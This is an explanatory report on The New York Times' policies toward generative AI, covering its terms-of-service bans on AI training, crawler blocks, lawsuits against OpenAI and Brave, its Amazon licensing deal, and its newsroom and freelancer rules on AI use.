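# The New York Times' Policies on Generative AI

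## The ban on AI training and the block on AI crawlers

The New York Times Company publishes The New York Times, the sports site The Athletic, and the Cooking and Games apps. Most of its revenue comes from subscriptions and advertising. In August 2023 the company forbade AI developers to use its material without written permission, and it told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to keep its crawler off the Times website. It has since tightened both measures. It also licenses its journalism to Amazon under a deal reported in May 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), and it uses AI in its own newsroom, where Zach Seward leads the A.I. Initiatives team.

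Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code from patterns learned from existing material. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, work with text. Before anyone uses a language model, developers train it on large amounts of existing text. The model predicts each next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word likelier. After enough repetitions, the model can write grammatically, imitate styles and state facts, and it can sometimes reproduce whole passages nearly word for word.

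Much of the training material comes from the web. Developers collect it with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, or take it from archives of pages that others have crawled. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, cites an analysis of C4, a Google data set used to train some language models. "News and Media" sites, a loose category that included Wikipedia, supplied 13% of its text. The Times was the fourth largest source among more than 15 million websites, behind Google Patents, Wikipedia and the ebook library Scribd, according to Popular Science's *The New York Times is the latest to go to battle*.

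Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question, so that a model can answer from them. If the model's training ended months ago, its training data won't include this morning's election result, but the software can open a news report from an hour ago for the model to restate.

Training and retrieval affect a publisher's income differently. Publishers object that training puts work they paid to produce into someone else's product without payment. Retrieval competes for readers. Publishers need people to visit their websites, as Jones (2023) explained in *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT*, and a chatbot that passes on the news may make the visit unnecessary. The Reuters Institute adds that a chatbot may attribute an error to the newspaper it drew on, or not link to it.

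Publishers can also sensibly let AI companies use their work. Some want their journalism to appear in chatbots' answers, and the Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to license news stories to OpenAI for training. Jones thought publishers who blocked OpenAI's crawler that summer might be pressing it to pay. The Times has since been combative in public. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger (2026), complained in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to the World News Media Congress in Marseille, that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies.

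### A contract, a request and a law

A publisher can put three barriers between an AI developer and an article, and they differ mainly in who can enforce them.

Terms of service are a contract that sets the conditions for using a company's website. The Times can enforce its terms against anyone who has agreed to them, by closing an account or bringing a claim. It treats continued use of its site as agreement and sends most disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. American courts have differed on how far such terms bind a visitor that, like a crawler, never clicks to accept them. A developer who gets the articles from someone else has made no agreement with the Times.

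Website owners use a public file, robots.txt, to ask named crawlers not to access certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, so the request takes effect only if the crawler's operator honors it.

Copyright law binds people even if they have not agreed to anything. To enforce its copyright, the Times has to sue, and a court has to find infringement. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work.

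### The August 2023 terms

The Times dated its new terms 3 August 2023. TheWrap's *New York Times Moves to Block AI Training From Published Content* reported a theory that the company was reacting to Google's recent argument that all web content should be open to mining unless publishers opt out. *Terms of Service* (2023) compares the December 2022 terms line by line with those of 25 August 2023. The AI wording in the later text matches what TheWrap quoted from the 3 August version.

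Section 2.1 already limited readers to personal, non-commercial use of the company's content, which includes text, photographs, illustrations, audio and video clips, metadata, and the "look and feel" of the site. In August 2023 the Times added a sentence saying that non-commercial use does not include developing "any software program", training an AI system, or giving another person an archived or cached data set that contains Times content, unless the Times has given prior written consent. The addition matters most for a university lab or a charity, which might otherwise have argued that its copying was non-commercial because it earned no money.

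Section 4.1 lists what nobody may do without the company's prior written consent. The Times added item (3), which bars using its content to develop software and again gives AI training as the example. Developers need this consent even for pages that open without a password.

The AI clause is very broad. Read literally, it covers a student who tests a spelling checker on a hundred Times headlines. It also changed less than the coverage suggested, because the December 2022 terms already prohibited automated scraping and archiving, with an exception for search engines that build an index. A developer whose crawler copied the site in early 2023 was in breach before the AI clause existed, if the terms bound that developer. The clause gave the Times a say over how people use an article after obtaining it by any means.

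In Section 4.2, the Times threatens "civil, criminal, and/or administrative penalties, fines, or sanctions" against the user and anyone who assists. That sentence also predates 2023 and doesn't specify an amount. A company cannot make conduct criminal by contract, so a prosecutor would need a statute.

The version in force, The New York Times' *Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 20 January 2026. The ban now covers models, algorithms and generative AI tools, and applies to operating an AI system as well as developing one. It explicitly covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower body of material), grounding (tying a model's answers to supplied documents) and retrieval. The 2023 wording did not clearly cover retrieval, because a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question is not obviously using it to develop software. A second comparison, *Terms of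 Service* (2026), sets the current text against a Spanish translation dated August 2024 and shows that the retrieval wording was in place by then.

| Rule | Earliest of the four versions to contain it |
|---|---|
| No automated scraping; no archiving, except for search indexes | December 2022 |
| No use in developing software, AI training included | August 2023 |
| No fine-tuning, grounding or retrieval; search engines may show only links and short snippets without AI synthesis | August 2024 |
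| No text and data mining under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive | August 2024 |
| No ignoring of robots.txt, which itself gives no consent | January 2026 |

The Times evidently intends the European item as its reservation of rights under Article 4, which permits text and data mining of works to which a person has lawful access unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. Under the newest rule, anyone bound by the terms who ignores robots.txt, previously only a request, now breaks them. The Times adds that the file does not amount to written consent, which counters the argument that a crawler missing from the list has permission to enter.

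### The GPTBot block

OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot on 7 August 2023, with instructions for turning it away. A website needs two lines in its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line of the robots.txt entry names the crawler, and the second gives the part of the site it should not visit. A single slash means the whole site. The entry works only if the operator has programmed the crawler to read the file and follow it.

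In mid-August Popular Science found that the Times was blocking the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, but not yet GPTBot. Editor & Publisher then reported that archived copies of the site's robots.txt file included the GPTBot entry as early as 17 August.

Many other publishers did the same. The Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and found that 48% were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The share was 79% in the United States and 20% in both Mexico and Poland. Print publications (57%) blocked more often than outlets that started online (31%). Only 24% of the sites blocked Google's AI crawler, perhaps because publishers feared losing their place in search results, although Google uses separate crawlers for search and AI. These figures are three years old, and they count sites that asked crawlers to stay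 out, whether or not the crawlers obeyed.

That same August, the Times was negotiating a licence with OpenAI. MediaPost's *'The New York Times' Blocks OpenAI Web Crawler* cited an NPR report that the talks had grown contentious enough for the Times' lawyers to consider a suit. In December 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging "unlawful use of The Times's work to create artificial intelligence products" (complaint quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair use question without a trial. By mid-November he had accepted 56 outside briefs but had not ruled.

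### Four hard cases

ChatGPT launched in 2022 and was trained on material that ran to September 2021. Any Times article in that material predates the AI clause, the GPTBot entry and GPTBot itself. A robots.txt entry affects only future visits, and copying that ended in 2021 cannot breach a clause from 2023. The Times could point to its older ban on scraping, but it would have to show that the developer had agreed to it. Popular Science noted at the time that developers cannot easily remove the articles from a finished model. The remaining route is a copyright claim. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, and Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department has taken their side. The news organisations answered in October 2026, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's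 Fair Use Arguments*, that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles.

AI developers can also get Times articles from other people's archives, without visiting the Times website. One such archive, Common Crawl, has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives them away. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Times' complaint against OpenAI put Common Crawl's share of the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, at 60%. The Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a Times spokesperson, Charlie Stadtlander, said Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, The Atlantic found many of the articles still in the archive. According to PPC Land, Stadtlander then said the Times understood that Common Crawl had deleted "the majority" of its content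 and was working on the rest.

Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, however, that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking them, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. If so, anyone who downloads the old files can presumably still get the old articles. Skrenta also says that the crawler honours robots.txt, which would mean the Times' dispute is mainly about older copies. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group that represents the Times among others, according to Search Engine Land, demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what it holds. The group's lawyer argued in a letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask to be left out.

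The Times has gone from asking the Internet Archive's crawlers to stay away to blocking them. The Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated, publicly viewable copies of web pages. In 2021 the Times disallowed one crawler associated with the Archive, according to The Intercept (2023). At the end of 2025 it disallowed another, archive.org_bot. It confirmed that it was also "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers in a Nieman Lab report that the community site Stormux reposted. A hard block works without the crawler's cooperation because the website doesn't send it the page. This prevents new copies but doesn't remove existing ones.

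According to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, the Times says it blocks the Archive because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies, among others, "unfettered access to Times content". That reason explains the 2025 block better than the 2021 one, which came before ChatGPT existed. The Intercept mentions another possible motive, which is that comparisons of archived versions of articles had sometimes embarrassed the newspaper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared. Lozo (2026) notes that some of the outlets that block the Archive still use it in their own reporting.

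Blocking the Internet Archive has spread among news publishers. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* counts 241 news sites in nine countries that disallow at least one of the Archive's crawlers, and by June 2026 Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reported about 340 local outlets in the United States alone. Evidence about blocking itself may be lost as a result, since Editor & Publisher's date for the GPTBot entry and the Reuters Institute's percentages both come from robots.txt files saved by the Wayback Machine.

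Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores it, and a website cannot use it to block a crawler by name without knowing that name. On 2 November 2026, the Times and three other newspapers filed separate lawsuits against Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave over AI scraping* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their allegations that Brave has never disclosed the name of the crawler behind its index of more than 30 billion pages, and that it sells AI companies access to the index. The complaints list Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. A Times spokesperson said that Brave had ignored repeated requests to stop.

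A website can address its robots.txt to all crawlers, as some publishers do, but it then has to make exceptions for the search engines it wants to allow, and it still relies on crawlers choosing to comply. The Times has instead gone to court with claims under copyright law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute that forbids bypassing technical protections. Neither claim requires Brave to have agreed to anything, whereas a claim under the January 2026 terms would.

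Section 4.1 of the terms forbids automated access and retrieval, with no exception for a single page or a paying reader. On that wording, a subscriber who asks a chatbot to open and summarise one Times article is in breach, even though section 2.3 lets readers copy certain content for personal use. The chatbot's maker may also be among those "assisting the user". The Times seems unlikely to pursue a reader over a summary. The GPTBot entry does not cover these requests, because OpenAI fetches pages at a user's request under a different name, ChatGPT-User, which a website has to list separately if it wants to refuse both.

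Copyright law may turn out to be stricter on chatbots that reproduce web pages in their answers than on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October 2026 to file a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI case. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Wikimedia considers the training of ChatGPT's models likely to be fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Wikimedia's view does not bind the court, but if Judge Stein adopted it, a developer might be able to train on millions of Times articles without paying and still need a licence to show readers the text of any of them.

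## The Amazon licence

On 29 May 2025 the Times announced its first licence for generative AI, a multiyear agreement with Amazon. It gives Amazon the written consent that the Times' terms of service require, both to train AI on Times material and to show that material in answers.

### What Amazon may do

Reuters' *New York Times, Amazon sign AI licensing deal* (2025) quotes the Times' description of the two uses. One is "training Amazon's proprietary foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a developer adapts to many products, so an article used in training may slightly affect any product Amazon builds on the model. The other is "real-time display of summaries and short excerpts" in Amazon products and services, such as the voice assistant Alexa. Someone who asks Alexa about last night's game might hear a summary of The Athletic's report.

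Amazon can stop displaying excerpts on the day the licence ends, but it can't easily undo training its models on Times articles. Alexa's answers depend on current news, while decades of old articles may be more useful for training.

The licence covers the news report, NYT Cooking and The Athletic, but not Wirecutter, the company's product-recommendation site. Asked why, a spokesperson said only that "Amazon and Wirecutter have a longstanding relationship", according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*. Wirecutter earns commissions when readers buy through its links, many of which lead to Amazon. The Times might lose commissions if Alexa read out Wirecutter's recommendations, which would be a good reason to exclude the site.

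The Times and Amazon did not announce a price or an end date, and they have not published the contract. Outsiders don't know whether the licence covers the archive or photographs, whether Alexa must credit the Times, or whether Amazon may keep using models trained on Times material after the licence expires.

### The price and the cost of suing

The Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, citing people familiar with the matter. The Times' revenue in 2024 was $2.586 billion, according to edgar.tools, a site that compiles company filings. Amazon's annual payment is between 0.77% and 0.97% of that revenue, and the upper end fits the Journal's description of it as "nearly 1%" of revenue.

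The company's accounts are consistent with the Journal's figure but don't confirm it. The New York Times Company (2026) reported "affiliate, licensing and other" revenue of $68.5 million for the first quarter of 2026. That was $5 million more than a year earlier, before the Amazon deal, and the company attributed the rise mainly to licensing. A fee of $20 million a year would add $5 million a quarter, although other licences may have contributed to the rise.

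As a rough comparison, the Journal reported that its parent, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, or about $50 million a year. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, agreed to a deal worth at least $25 million to $30 million over three years. The contracts cover different titles and uses, so the Times did not necessarily get a worse price than News Corp.

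Since the first quarter of 2024, the Times has separately reported what it spends on lawsuits over the use of its journalism in generative AI. The annual figures below come from edgar.tools. For 2026, PPC Land (2026) gives $8.8 million for the first half, and *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026) gives $3.8 million for the third quarter. The last column assumes Amazon has paid the reported price evenly since June 2025.

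| Period | Generative AI litigation costs | Amazon's payments, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11 million | none |
| 2025 | $13 million | $12–15 million |
| January to September 2026 | $12.6 million | $15–19 million |
| Total | about $37 million | $27–33 million |

On these assumptions, the licence now brings in more each year than the lawsuits cost, but it has not yet covered their total cost. Sulzberger said in June 2026 that the litigation had cost "over 20 million dollars". The costs reported in the filings had already reached about $28 million by the end of March, so he was either rounding down or leaving out the newer case against Perplexity, an AI search company.

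The Amazon deal raises the Times's adjusted operating profit, which includes licensing revenue and is the measure the company offers investors as a guide to its ongoing business. The Times treats the legal costs of its lawsuits as a special item and leaves them out of that measure.

Both sums are small for the company. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reported digital subscription revenue of $421.3 million for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the Times's digital subscriptions bring in as much as Amazon's annual payment in about five days.

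### The case for licensing and suing at once

The Times licenses its journalism to Amazon while suing other AI companies for using it. Sulzberger's speech in Marseille, which Brodner reprinted in *The Speech We Have Needed*, is the fullest recent defence of this position and rests on three premises.

When the Amazon deal was announced, the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, told staff that "high-quality journalism is worth paying for". The publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, argued that AI companies need talent, computing power, energy and data, and pay for all of them except data. The Times spent more than $2 billion in 2025 to produce nearly half a million articles, photographs, videos and podcasts. Private American AI investment reached nearly $350 billion that year, and Sulzberger estimated that less than half of 1% of it goes to the people whose work supplies the data. His estimate is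 a guess based on the few deals whose size is known. It suggests that AI companies could pay more, but it doesn't show how much they owe.

The second premise is that a developer must ask permission. Kopit Levien said in September 2026 that a model maker using Times work to develop generative AI needs "a commercial agreement with us" (Katz, 2026, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*). Most of the legal dispute is about this premise. OpenAI claims fair use and, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday".

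The third is that the owner controls how others use the work. Sulzberger advised publishers to "deal carefully" and to ask before signing whether the payment is close to fair value and whether they keep meaningful control over how their work is used. The Times evidently kept some control over display, since the deal allows only summaries and short excerpts and excludes Wirecutter. Its control over training is harder to judge without the contract.

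If all three premises hold, the Times is consistent. Amazon pays for its work under an agreement, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to the Times, used it without an agreement. Similarly, a photographer can sell a picture to one magazine and sue another for printing it without permission. Sulzberger called licensing deals "reasonable", so the Times has not contradicted itself by treating training on journalism as wrong at any price.

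His speech does raise the possibility that Amazon's fee is well below fair value. He told publishers that AI companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless", which gives those companies great leverage when negotiating fees.

### Why a licence can matter in court

A publisher in a fair use case can point to lost readers or lost licence fees to show market harm. The argument for lost fees is that if AI developers buy permission to use news, a market for that permission exists, and a developer who copies without paying deprives the publisher of a sale.

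The federal appeals court for New York accepted a version of this argument in 1994, in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*. Scientists at the oil company had photocopied journal articles, and publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm. Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI case, has to follow that court's precedents.

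The Amazon licence is useful evidence because it covers training and display, the uses in dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI's own licences with The Washington Post, The Atlantic, The Guardian and News Corp, listed by GeekWire, are also useful. But the only known price for the Amazon deal is a single sum for both uses, so it doesn't show what training alone is worth. Newer contracts may show even less about training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

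Critics reply that the argument from fees is circular. A publisher loses a fee only if the copier needed a licence, and fair use doesn't require one. A judge who counts the lost fee as harm has therefore already assumed that the copying wasn't fair use. If such fees counted, any copyright owner could defeat fair use by naming a price. Critics add that an AI company that buys a licence doesn't concede that it needed one. It may be paying for a reliable feed, for articles behind a paywall or to avoid a lawsuit.

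The Texaco court tried to avoid this circularity by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 2006, in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, it added that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, one that gives the work a new purpose. In 2025, two California judges refused to count lost fees for AI training, in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but their rulings don't bind Stein. The Times probably has to persuade him that OpenAI's use is not transformative before the Amazon licence can help its case.

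The Times is trying to do so, but it also argues that the AI products compete with its journalism, which it says the California plaintiffs failed to show (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). That argument seems stronger because it is not circular. The Times loses a reader who gets the news from ChatGPT instead, whether or not OpenAI owed a fee. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's responses do not replace the newspaper. The Justice Department told the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Durkin Richer, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026).

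### Who gains from the money

Small publishers can rarely get a deal like the Times's. Sulzberger acknowledged that AI companies have offered many of them nothing, and that most cannot afford to sue. *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report that one of its authors summarised for Brookings, finds that the licensing market is forming under conditions similar to those that damaged journalism in the era of search and social media.

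The Times has responded with collective action, joining SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences, in October 2026, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 members joined in the same expansion, including Agence France-Presse and The Economist. Standards could spare a small newspaper the cost of drafting a contract, but they can't make an AI company want its articles. A court victory for the Times would help more, since it would give small publishers a stronger legal claim. The Justice Department argues that such a ruling would instead put small publishers at a disadvantage, according to *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

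Journalists may receive none of the money directly. Under American law, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, so Amazon pays the company. The rights of outside contributors depend on their contracts. The companies did not announce a share of the money for either group.

The company can argue that licensing revenue helps pay for the newsroom. In the first quarter of 2026, its cost of revenue rose by $28 million from a year earlier, mainly because it spent more on pay and benefits for its journalism. Amazon's payment for a quarter would cover about a fifth of that increase. But nobody can trace Amazon's money to a reporter's salary, and paying journalists more as the company grows is not the same as giving them a share of the licensing revenue.

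The Times could also lose readers because of the licence. Digital subscribers paid an average of $9.93 per 28 days in the third quarter of 2026, or about $129 a year. If Alexa's summaries led 155,000 to 193,000 people to cancel or never subscribe, equivalent to 1.2% to 1.5% of the company's digital subscribers, the lost revenue would equal Amazon's payment. Short excerpts on a voice assistant seem unlikely to drive away that many people on their own. The risk would grow if the Times licensed the same use to many chatbots. Sulzberger doubts that licence fees will make up for what publishers lose to AI products.

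### Developments since the deal

It is unclear how far Amazon has used either permission. Users can hear or see when Alexa draws on the Times, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Amazon has trained a model on Times articles, because a finished model contains no list of the articles used to train it.

The Times does not appear to have announced another AI licence by early December 2026, but its lawsuits may lead to one. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reported that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Kelly thinks OpenAI may settle with the Times too. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, reported that newly unsealed material from the OpenAI case could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. But if the Times settled before Judge Stein ruled, smaller publishers would have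 to wait for another case to learn whether AI companies need their permission.

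## What journalists and contributors may use AI for

In December 2023, the month it sued OpenAI, the Times hired Zach Seward to work out how its journalists should use generative AI. Executive editor Joe Kahn announced the appointment in a memo, reprinted in full in Roush's *NY Times hires Seward to oversee AI initiatives* (2023). Kahn asked how Times journalism should benefit from the technology, whether it could help people work faster, and where the newsroom should "draw the red lines".

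He partly answered the last question, writing that Times journalism "will always be reported, written and edited by our expert journalists". Seward, a founding editor of the business site Quartz, had to agree on principles with the newsroom's leaders, build a small team to test tools, and design training.

### The principles of March 2024

The newsroom adopted three principles on 14 March 2024, and InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reprints them. Seward and Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, issued them. The principles apply to both news and Opinion.

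The principle that AI is "a tool in service of our mission" requires journalists to have a journalistic purpose for using it, such as uncovering facts or reaching more people through translations. Almost any use could qualify, including the summaries described in Tani's *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (2026).

The principle of "human guidance and review" is stricter because it requires journalists to start from facts they have vetted and editors to review the output. Both requirements are easy to meet if an editor asks for a summary of a published article, since the editor can compare the summary with the article. If a reporter asks a chatbot what a politician has said about trade, there are no vetted facts to start from, and the reporter has to find the original remarks. Journalists remain responsible for what they report, "however the report is created".

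Under its transparency principle, the Times says it should tell readers how it made a piece of work and, after "substantial use" of generative AI, explain how human oversight reduced risks such as bias or inaccuracy. It does not define substantial use, but the term probably covers an investigation that relied on a model to sort thousands of documents and not a headline that an editor picked from five AI suggestions.

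### Assistance and authorship

In February 2025 the Times gave staff more detailed guidance than its principles provided, opened AI training to the newsroom and approved a list of tools, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). The guidance's central rule is that staff should not use AI to draft or significantly revise an article. Under this rule, using AI counts as assistance only if the journalist decides what the article says and writes nearly all of it.

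Staff may use AI to do research, ask questions about their own documents, analyse the Times' documents and images, and think up questions for an interview with the head of a start-up. They may also have it propose search headlines, summaries, news quizzes and social media posts.

It is less clear how much editing is allowed. Staff may ask AI for suggested edits, and one of the sample prompts is "Can you revise this paragraph to make it tighter?" But a reporter who used that prompt on every paragraph of an article would surely have revised it significantly. Semafor mentions no threshold, so reporters and editors presumably have to judge how much revision is too much.

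Times staff may not enter confidential source material into AI tools, and the company warned that misusing unapproved tools could waive its right to protect sources and notes. Many American states let journalists refuse to hand over such material in court. But a reporter who pastes an interview into a chatbot gives it to another company, which may keep a copy that a court could order it to produce.

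Staff may not enter other people's copyrighted work into AI tools. A reporter who pastes a rival's article into a chatbot copies it and passes it to the developer, which would be awkward for the Times because it is suing developers over copying. The sample prompts avoid this problem because they concern Times articles, the Times podcast *Hard Fork*, a Shakespeare play and a federal government report, which either belong to the Times or are free for anyone to copy. Staff also may not use AI to get around paywalls, which the Times relies on for its own subscription income.

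The Times also has a copyright reason to limit AI drafting. American copyright protects human expression, and the law firm Reed Smith warns that publishers relying on AI might be unable to stop others from copying parts of a story. The Times would then own less of what it licenses to companies such as Amazon.

Drafting with AI also threatens accuracy. A language model can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and an editor cannot tell from the draft which sentences came from reporting. Reporters make mistakes too, but they can usually say where they got a fact. The Times does not publish AI-generated pictures or video except to demonstrate the technology, and it labels them when it does. This is presumably because readers treat a news photograph as evidence that something happened.

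### Stricter rules for contributors

On 12 May 2026 the standards editor, Susan Wessling, emailed all the paper's freelancers about AI. Pugliese published the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, and Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* quoted the longer policy linked in the email. Contributors may not use generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing.

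Wessling also barred contributors from submitting anything they have put into an AI tool, even if it contains no AI wording. A writer who asks a chatbot to check a draft for mistakes and ignores every suggestion would still break the rule by submitting the draft. The policy names chatbots, image generators and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results whether or not the user asks for them.

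| Use of generative AI | Staff | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Allowed | Allowed at a "high level", without entering material for the story |
| Questions about one's own documents | Allowed, except for confidential source material | Forbidden |
| Tightening a paragraph | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Drafting or significantly revising an article | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reporting on the tools themselves | Allowed, with labels on any AI images | Allowed with prior written approval |

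The Times has some good reasons for treating staff and contributors differently. It can choose the tools its staff use, have its lawyers approve them, and train people to use them. A contributor may have a free account whose terms the Times hasn't reviewed. A flat ban is also easier to explain to someone who writes for the paper once a year than a phrase like "significantly revise".

These are better reasons for keeping contributors' material out of unapproved tools than for banning AI editing altogether. A chatbot that can safely tighten a staff reporter's paragraph can do the same for a contributor's, and the Times could offer contributors an approved tool. Wessling herself wrote that readers "do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists". The ban makes most sense for essays and criticism, which people read for one writer's thinking and voice, but staff columnists and critics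 write those too.

Staff also make mistakes with AI. *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's tracker of such errors, lists a Times article by the paper's Canada bureau chief that attributed to the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, words he had not said (Tobitt, 2026). An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The article appeared on 15 April 2026. The Times corrected it weeks later and added that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned".

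In the correction, the Times faults the reporter for not checking, and does not object to the use of the tool. That fits the 2025 guidance, which allows using AI for research. It fits the 2024 principles less well, because the reporter started with a chatbot's output rather than vetted facts. A contributor who relied on a chatbot in the same way would probably have broken the rules even if the quotation had been accurate.

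### Three cases from contributors

Alex Preston, an author and critic, reviewed Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* for the Times in January 2026. In March, a reader pointed out similarities to a Guardian review from August 2025. Preston admitted using an AI tool, and the Times added an editors' note and stopped working with him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*.

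TheWrap reports that Preston told the newspaper the tool had helped draft the review, but he told TheWrap that he had used an editing tool "improperly on a draft I had written". Even if he wrote the draft himself, the tool seems to have done more than polish it, because polishing would not normally bring in language from someone else's review. If the tool supplied content, Preston broke the staff rule as well as the one for contributors. The copying would have been a violation even without AI, but Preston says he failed to notice the overlap, which a writer copying by hand would have known about.

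In April the Times Guild, the union that represents Times journalists and other staff, cited the review in a letter that called the company's AI policies inadequate, Bolies (2026) reported. The Guild argued that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, intentionally or not. The Preston case mainly suggests that editors could not tell when someone had broken the rules. It is only weak evidence that the rules were too loose, since the Times treated what he did as a serious violation.

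The "Modern Love" case is less clear-cut. In March 2026, a contributor to the column, which publishes personal essays about relationships, was publicly accused of generating hers with AI. She told Futurism that she had used chatbots to conceptualise and edit it. Authorship matters more here than in a news report, because readers of a personal essay want to know how the writer herself would put it. Accuracy is a weaker objection, since the writer is often the only witness to what she describes.

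As worded, the May 2026 policy forbade editing the essay with a chatbot, though using one to conceptualise it might count as high-level brainstorming if she entered none of her own material. Under the 2025 guidance, however, a staff writer could have asked for the same edits, provided they were not significant.

Photographers may break the Times' AI rules without knowing it. In November 2026, the director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and a deputy, Josh Haner, told contributing photographers to avoid Adobe's Photoshop 2027 on Times assignments, at least for now, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026). They warned that its features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" (*NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features*, Slashdot, 2026). These features could produce metadata, the fields in a file that record how someone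 took and edited a picture, that identifies a real photograph as AI-generated.

Adobe's software automatically writes a label into a file when someone uses what the company calls a qualifying generative tool. The user cannot turn this off, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). The label follows C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Laws in California and the European Union require such labels. A photographer who used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust could therefore get an AI label on an otherwise untouched picture, and a website might show that label to readers.

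The Times already says it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" news photographs, apart from minimal colour correction. A photographer who follows that rule has little reason to choose a generative tool, so the new instruction mainly guards against accidents, though it does not prevent all of them. The fuller Chinese version of the same article, *Photoshop 2027 的 AI 標記與紐約時報給接案攝影師的限制* (2026), says Adobe began adding the labels to its programs in August, so generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may add them too. A ban on one version is crude, but photographers can follow it without working out which buttons use generative AI.

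### What AI detectors can and cannot show

A photograph's label comes from the software that edited it, but articles usually carry no such record, so readers who suspect AI writing use detectors. On 25 November 2026, the Times published an opinion essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector, which rated more than 70% of the text as probably AI-generated. Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*.

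Alpert denies using AI to write the essay. He says he knows the Times' rules and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with Times editors. He also says he has occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. If a language model generated those suggestions, accepting even a punctuation fix may have broken a literal reading of the ban on using AI to "clean up" writing. The Times seems unlikely to enforce the rule that far.

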